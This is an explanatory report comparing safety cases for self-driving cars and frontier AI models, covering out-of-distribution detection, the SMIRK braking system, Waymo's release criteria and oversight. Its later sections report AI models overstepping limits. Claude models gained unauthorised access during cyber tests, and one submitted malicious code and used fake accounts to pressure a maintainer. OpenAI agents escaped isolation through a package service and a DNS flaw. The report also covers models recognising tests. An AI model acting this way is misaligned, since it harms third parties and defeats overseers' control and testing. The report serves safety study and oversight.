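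*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2023), a study by Henriksson, Berger and colleagues that did not involve Warg, measured how well one detection method works. The researchers used three networks that label every pixel of a street image as road, car, person and so on, all trained on the same collection of images, mostly from German cities. For each pixel, the method measures how far the network's output is from its typical output for that label, and rejects the pixel if the distance is too large. A stricter threshold should leave fewer errors but also fewer labelled pixels.

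The researchers' example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with at least 50% of pixels still labelled. Risk here measures how far the predicted areas differ from the true ones. The table shows the share of pixels that the best and worst networks could label without exceeding 15% risk.

| Test images | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|
| New cities in the original collection | 99% | 98% |
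| Karlsruhe, Germany (validation set) | 93% | 46% |
| South-east Germany | 43% | under 1% |
| United States | under 1% | under 1% |
| Israel | under 1% | under 1% |

Distance from the training cities was only one cause. The collections also differed in their cameras and in how people had labelled the images, which may explain the poor results in south-east Germany. A developer therefore can't define the ODD by country alone and assume the network will work throughout it.

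For one network, a stricter detector threshold sometimes increased the risk because it removed more correct labels than wrong ones. The results are optimistic, since the researchers tried 60 thresholds on every image, which a moving car could not do. They also point out that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the danger, because the rejected pixels may still show a pedestrian. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) adds that earlier driving research covered a narrow range of detectors under limited conditions.

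### A complete case for a narrow function

Borg and colleagues, a group that also did not include Warg, built a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers say that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with the car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

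The requirements are measurable. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, the component must identify pedestrians up to 80 metres away with 93% accuracy. Within 50 metres, it may miss no more than 7% of them. Missing a pedestrian in one image matters less if the component detects them in the next, so another requirement covers sequences of five images. In 99% of these sequences, the component must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

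The team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with other shapes, such as cones and spheres, varying the speed, angle and distance. They used different simulated people for training and final verification, so the network had not been trained on the child or the road worker used in verification. Even for this small ODD, the safety case needed 34 kinds of supporting material, including requirements, test logs and arguments.

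These tests could not establish the very low failure rates that a risk norm may require. The final verification data contained 1,848 scenarios with three simulated people. If these were a random sample and the component failed in none of them, the team could be 95% confident of a failure rate below about one in 600. In the urban example of Krook and colleagues, at most one pedestrian encounter in 100,000 may end in an impact at 30 to 40 km/h. The SMIRK scenarios are also a systematic grid, not a random sample of real encounters, so they are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often the car would fail.

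SMIRK also has a safety cage, but a more complicated one. It combines simple rules, such as rejecting any pedestrian detected in mid-air, with an anomaly detector that is itself a neural network. The cage is meant to keep the car from braking for something that is not a pedestrian, because such braking could be fatal and the driver could not counteract it. If the cage rejects a real pedestrian, the car will not brake automatically, but the driver still can. A car with no driver lacks this backup, so blocking an output is safe only if the car has something safe to do instead.

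### An ODD for a general-purpose model

The developer of a frontier AI model could define its limits by the permitted uses, the tools the model can operate and the inputs that a filter lets through, instead of by road type or weather. The four strategies for cars have rough equivalents. Removing a tool is like building in a speed limit, since a model without an email tool can't send email. For the other three, the developer could check a customer's identity before giving access, fix a list of websites that an agent may visit, and screen each request while the model is running.

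Limits on tools are the closest to an ODD, because engineers can inspect and test them. Permitted uses are harder to enforce. A car can measure rainfall, but a request about a software vulnerability may look the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. A policy that only lists forbidden uses also works like a permissive ODD, because it allows any use that nobody foresaw. A restrictive ODD would be safer but would remove much of the generality that makes the model useful, so it is more realistic for a single product, such as a coding agent that can change files in one project and has no internet access.

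The developer also has to verify that the limits are in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A safety case that relied on the models having no internet access would have been wrong, however carefully the testers had scored the models' answers. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents.

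A simple monitor can judge only some kinds of model output. A few lines of ordinary software can refuse payments above a certain amount, or stop an agent from deleting files outside its project. They can't detect a hidden weakness in a long piece of code, or wrong medical advice. Judging that takes abilities similar to the model's own, so the developer would probably use a second AI model as the monitor. This would give up the main advantage of the safety cage, which is that it is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The developer would need separate evidence for the second model, including evidence that it does not miss the same errors as the first.

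### From inability to behaviour

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans and colleagues proposed an early test-based argument that applies the inability argument to cyberattacks. The developer derives test tasks from the ways the model could contribute to unacceptable harm, decides how to run the tests and connects the results to the main claim. The tasks have the same role as SMIRK's scenarios, and the argument is only as good as the match between the tasks and real attacks.

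An inability argument no longer holds once models can do the tasks. The developer then needs evidence about how a capable model will behave, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been developing tests for this. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025) contrasts tests of what models can do with tests of whether they will misbehave given the opportunity. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) built scenarios that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment, but they still list models' awareness of being tested as a limitation.

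A frontier model might behave better because it recognises a test, and good results would then be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The SMIRK tests have no close parallel to this limitation. Their simulated images may differ from real ones, but a pedestrian detector does not behave better because it recognises a test.

An example of the problem occurred in July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests deliberately allowed open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious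 case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

One possible explanation is that the model thought everyone involved was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by recreating the exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about the test therefore seems an inadequate excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as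 important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's tests, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The lower rate can't be used in a safety case as evidence about deployment until testers have separated the two effects.

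Even without this problem, a small number of good results would be weak evidence. If all 43 runs had gone well, the testers could have been 95% confident only that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 7% of such runs. They would also have had to assume that it behaves the same way outside the test. More runs would lower the 7% figure but would not make that assumption more likely to be true.

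AISI responded by strengthening the limits around the model. It has improved its security and monitoring, and says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The safety cage follows the same principle, since it should work however the network fails. AISI's cyber tests also no longer provide internet access by default. That limit is practical for a laboratory, but many customers want an agent because it can use the internet.

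## Evidence from deployment and outside review

A test result applies to the version that engineers tested, but manufacturers send new software to cars already on the road, and AI companies regularly replace their models. Someone has to check that the safety case stays correct for each new version.

### A case for every version

Developers traditionally write a safety case once, for a finished product. Warg and colleagues argued in 2019 that this does not suit products with frequent new versions, especially if they also come in many variants. For example, a manufacturer with four vehicle models, three sets of sensors and two markets may have 24 configurations. If it updated each one monthly, it would need 288 complete safety cases a year.

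Their alternative is a continuous assurance case, which the developer updates and assesses with every version. Engineers build the product from separate components and write a contract for each, stating what the component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. The assurance case has matching modules, so the argument about one component can rely on another's contract without repeating the evidence behind it. Assessment takes place throughout development rather than only at the end.

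Suppose a manufacturer retrains its pedestrian detector to work better at dusk. The detector's contract guarantees that it reports a pedestrian within 0.2 seconds if the camera is clean, and the braking argument relies on that figure. If the new detector still meets the contract, the engineers replace the test results in the detector's module and leave the braking argument unchanged. An assessor then reviews that module and its links to the rest of the case.

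But the new detector might need 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres in the extra tenth of a second, so the braking argument no longer holds. The engineers can make the detector faster, or change the contract and repeat the braking analysis. If a car would still stop in time but a truck with the same detector would not, the manufacturer could release the update for cars only. After release, the engineers may find that cameras get dirty more often than assumed in the contract, and they then have to account for this in the next version of the safety case.

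This saves work only if the contracts cover every important way the components affect each other. Retraining makes that difficult, because a neural network can improve on average and still get worse in a situation the old version handled well. Engineers may also have tuned the planning software to the old detector's typical mistakes without writing this down. Cassel, Beckman and colleagues point out in *DevOps Safety* that safety depends on how the whole vehicle behaves in its environment, so checking the software alone is not enough.

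### From theory to the road

Warg's SALIENCE4CAV project worked on this problem for both road and mining vehicles. According to RISE's project page, the idea was to let manufacturers introduce an automated function for a few uses and extend it through updates. The project's 15 open publications cover safety contracts for fast-moving development, precautionary driving, safe emergency manoeuvres for cooperating vehicles, and out-of-distribution detection.

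The project members write in their summary for Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded the project, that they developed the methods mainly in theory, with simulations in some cases. They validated the results through peer review, presentations and feedback from industrial partners. This is reasonable support for the ideas, but it does not show that a manufacturer could use the methods to keep a full safety case up to date at an acceptable cost.

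Later work suggests that this is still difficult. Cassel and colleagues, who include Rolf Johansson from the 2019 paper and engineers from Scania and Einride, report that much of the analysis for each release is still manual, including finding out what a change affects. They estimate that simply combining rapid software development with traditional safety standards would cause delays of many months at best and years at worst. They want to describe the whole system in a machine-readable form so that software can trace the effects of a change automatically.

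Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, add that a case can become invalid even without an update, for instance when a component wears out. Someone then has to notice the problem while the vehicle is on the road. But Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as still conceptual, not operational.

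### How Waymo approves a new version

Waymo already runs cars without drivers, so it has had to find a working procedure for deciding whether a new version is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria it uses.

Several criteria concern how the car drives. Waymo predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a benchmark for human drivers. It also simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares the car's response with that of a reference driver, such as a model of someone who is unimpaired and watching the road. Other criteria cover traffic rules, cybersecurity and cars that stop where they should not. A few concern the company's work, such as whether engineers have finished the planned hazard analyses.

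Waymo's senior staff weigh the twelve results together rather than adding them into one figure, because Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total unachievable at present. This approach is less exact than the risk norm of Warg and colleagues, but it lets the company consider evidence that cannot be expressed as a frequency.

The company combines tests of the new version with still-relevant records from earlier versions. This way it doesn't have to start collecting mileage again after every update, but it has to justify treating the old records as evidence about the new software.

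The approval also determines how the company releases the new version. Waymo can introduce it gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, divide that mileage between cities, or leave out a new condition such as denser fog. It then checks whether the cars perform as predicted and can suspend all or part of the service. If the prediction was too optimistic, a small first release limits the harm. Favarò and colleagues say a single event has been enough to block a release or restrict one already on the road. But they are Waymo employees, and they give no target values, so outsiders can't tell from the paper how strict the criteria are.

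### Safety over the whole life of a model

Safety engineers often criticize safety cases for frontier AI for starting too late. Feakins and colleagues argue that most proposals justify a finished system because its developer has tested it and found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests of what happens when a bird hits a propeller are only one step in that argument.

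For an AI model, such decisions could include removing information about biological weapons from the training data, or considering the risks of an architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues sketch a case around the hazards of help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, they want arguments about development, deployment and the period after deployment.

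Carmakers don't always meet this standard themselves. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, report that the automotive industry widely treats the safety argument as a task to finish at the end of development. Engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, a bias that has led to severe incidents in aviation. Loba and colleagues want engineers to start the argument in the concept phase, when they can still change the design if they find a gap in the argument.

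Developers still need to test a model even if they made good decisions while building it. Removing dangerous material from the training data, for example, is a sensible precaution, but the developer still has to test whether the model can work out the missing information. The criticism is therefore best understood as a demand for more kinds of evidence, with no less weight given to testing.

In their 2025 paper *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, Hilton and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute argue that a clear safety argument helps a company's board, its customers or a third party judge whether a system is safe. They also argue that writing and reviewing safety cases would help companies fulfil many of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises from 2024.

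Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Hilton and colleagues discuss steps during development, but object to their idea of a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because they think it splits up decisions that affect each other. A company has to decide whether to begin training long before it has evidence about the finished model, so separate cases still seem reasonable if the assumptions of each are carried into the next, much as they are between modules in a continuous assurance case.

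Feakins and colleagues also disagree with the paper about organisational culture. They read it as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, and suggest instead that more capable systems have a greater need for a safe organisation around them.

### Do safety cases distort reasoning?

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The concern is plausible, because a team that has to conclude that a system is safe has a reason to look for support and explain away contrary evidence.

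Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers know this problem as "paper safety", where making the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise in approving a decision already made. They see it as a sign of a badly made case, since making a good one involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This answers only part of the objection, because a team under commercial pressure can be selective about evidence at every stage. The aviation incidents suggest that collecting evidence without an argument doesn't solve the problem either. Someone still has to decide which evidence would count against release, preferably before seeing the results.

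Waymo has one team develop the evaluation methods and another write the safety case. Favarò and colleagues say this reduces confirmation bias and helps find reasons the argument might be wrong. An internal reviewer then checks the case for bias.

Clymer and colleagues suggested a different remedy for frontier AI, in which reviewers also consider a "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. But they note that risk cases were originally a replacement for safety cases, so the rejection is weak evidence about using the two together.

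### Dynamic safety cases

The closest counterpart in frontier AI to Warg's proposal is *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, which Cârlan and colleagues published in 2024. Their system borrows a method from self-driving cars, connecting claims in the safety case to measurements called safety performance indicators, which the automated-vehicle standard UL 4600 recommends. When new data no longer support a claim, software flags it so that people can revise the argument. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate this on a safety case about cyberattacks.

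For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack because it scores below a set level on a test. If users find a way of prompting the model that raises its score above that level, the system would flag the claim and everything that depends on it. The developer could then add safeguards or restrict access.

Warg and colleagues designed their process mainly around new versions of a product. A dynamic safety case for frontier AI also has to cover situations where the model stays the same but new tools or prompting methods make it more capable. When the model changes, the developer may be able to reuse less of the safety case than a carmaker could. A filter or a payment limit can have its own contract, but retraining a language model can put every claim about its behaviour in doubt.

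The indicators also cover only the risks that someone has already included, so software can flag a claim that has lost its support but won't detect a missing one. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the first version of the argument still has to be correct, particularly where the possible harm is severe.

### Safety cases during training

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safety Measures for AI in Development* (2026), agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages. The models also reached the internet through that service. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI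 did not plan to release, so a safety case written for release would not have covered it.

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It expects that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The proposal partly meets what Feakins and colleagues want, because it applies before the model is finished.

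OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. Once staff use the model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI depends more on alignment tests, filters and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates misuse across accounts.

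A second incident shows how evidence from operation can correct a safety argument. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by using a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

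The assumption that the training system had no internet access was false, but the monitoring worked. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. This control addresses the slowest step in September, but someone still has to recognise the problem and give the order.

### Who can check a case and stop a release

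At Waymo, the people who run each evaluation method report to a committee of senior leaders, which recommends whether to release a new version. A Safety Board then decides. Everyone in this process, including the independent reviewers, works for the company.

In Europe, a public authority also has to approve an automated vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the UN and EU rules require manufacturers to prove that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The rules count a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a car with a competent and careful driver. Loba and colleagues (2026) confirm that international rules require a safety argument for this approval, and add that courts may examine it again after an accident. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

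OpenAI's arrangements look more like Waymo's. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but the advisory group and the board committee still have these roles. Outsiders test the most capable models before public release. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on the July incident.

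Outside reviewers can find problems in a company's own risk report, as METR did in its November 2026 reviews of Anthropic. With access to internal data, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

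Those readers still cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. In the automotive field, Waymo also leaves its targets out of its paper on release criteria. A vehicle authority can refuse approval if the evidence does not convince it, but METR can only publish its disagreement.

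Governments could give outside reviewers a stronger position. In September 2026, OpenAI announced support for mandatory national safety requirements and for California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. The European Commission can already restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market, but under the AI Act, developers, unlike vehicle manufacturers, do not need approval before release.

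Even a regulator with that power might act too late, because both OpenAI incidents happened during research, when no one had applied to release anything. To prevent such incidents, an outside reviewer would need access to the company's training systems and the authority to stop a training run.
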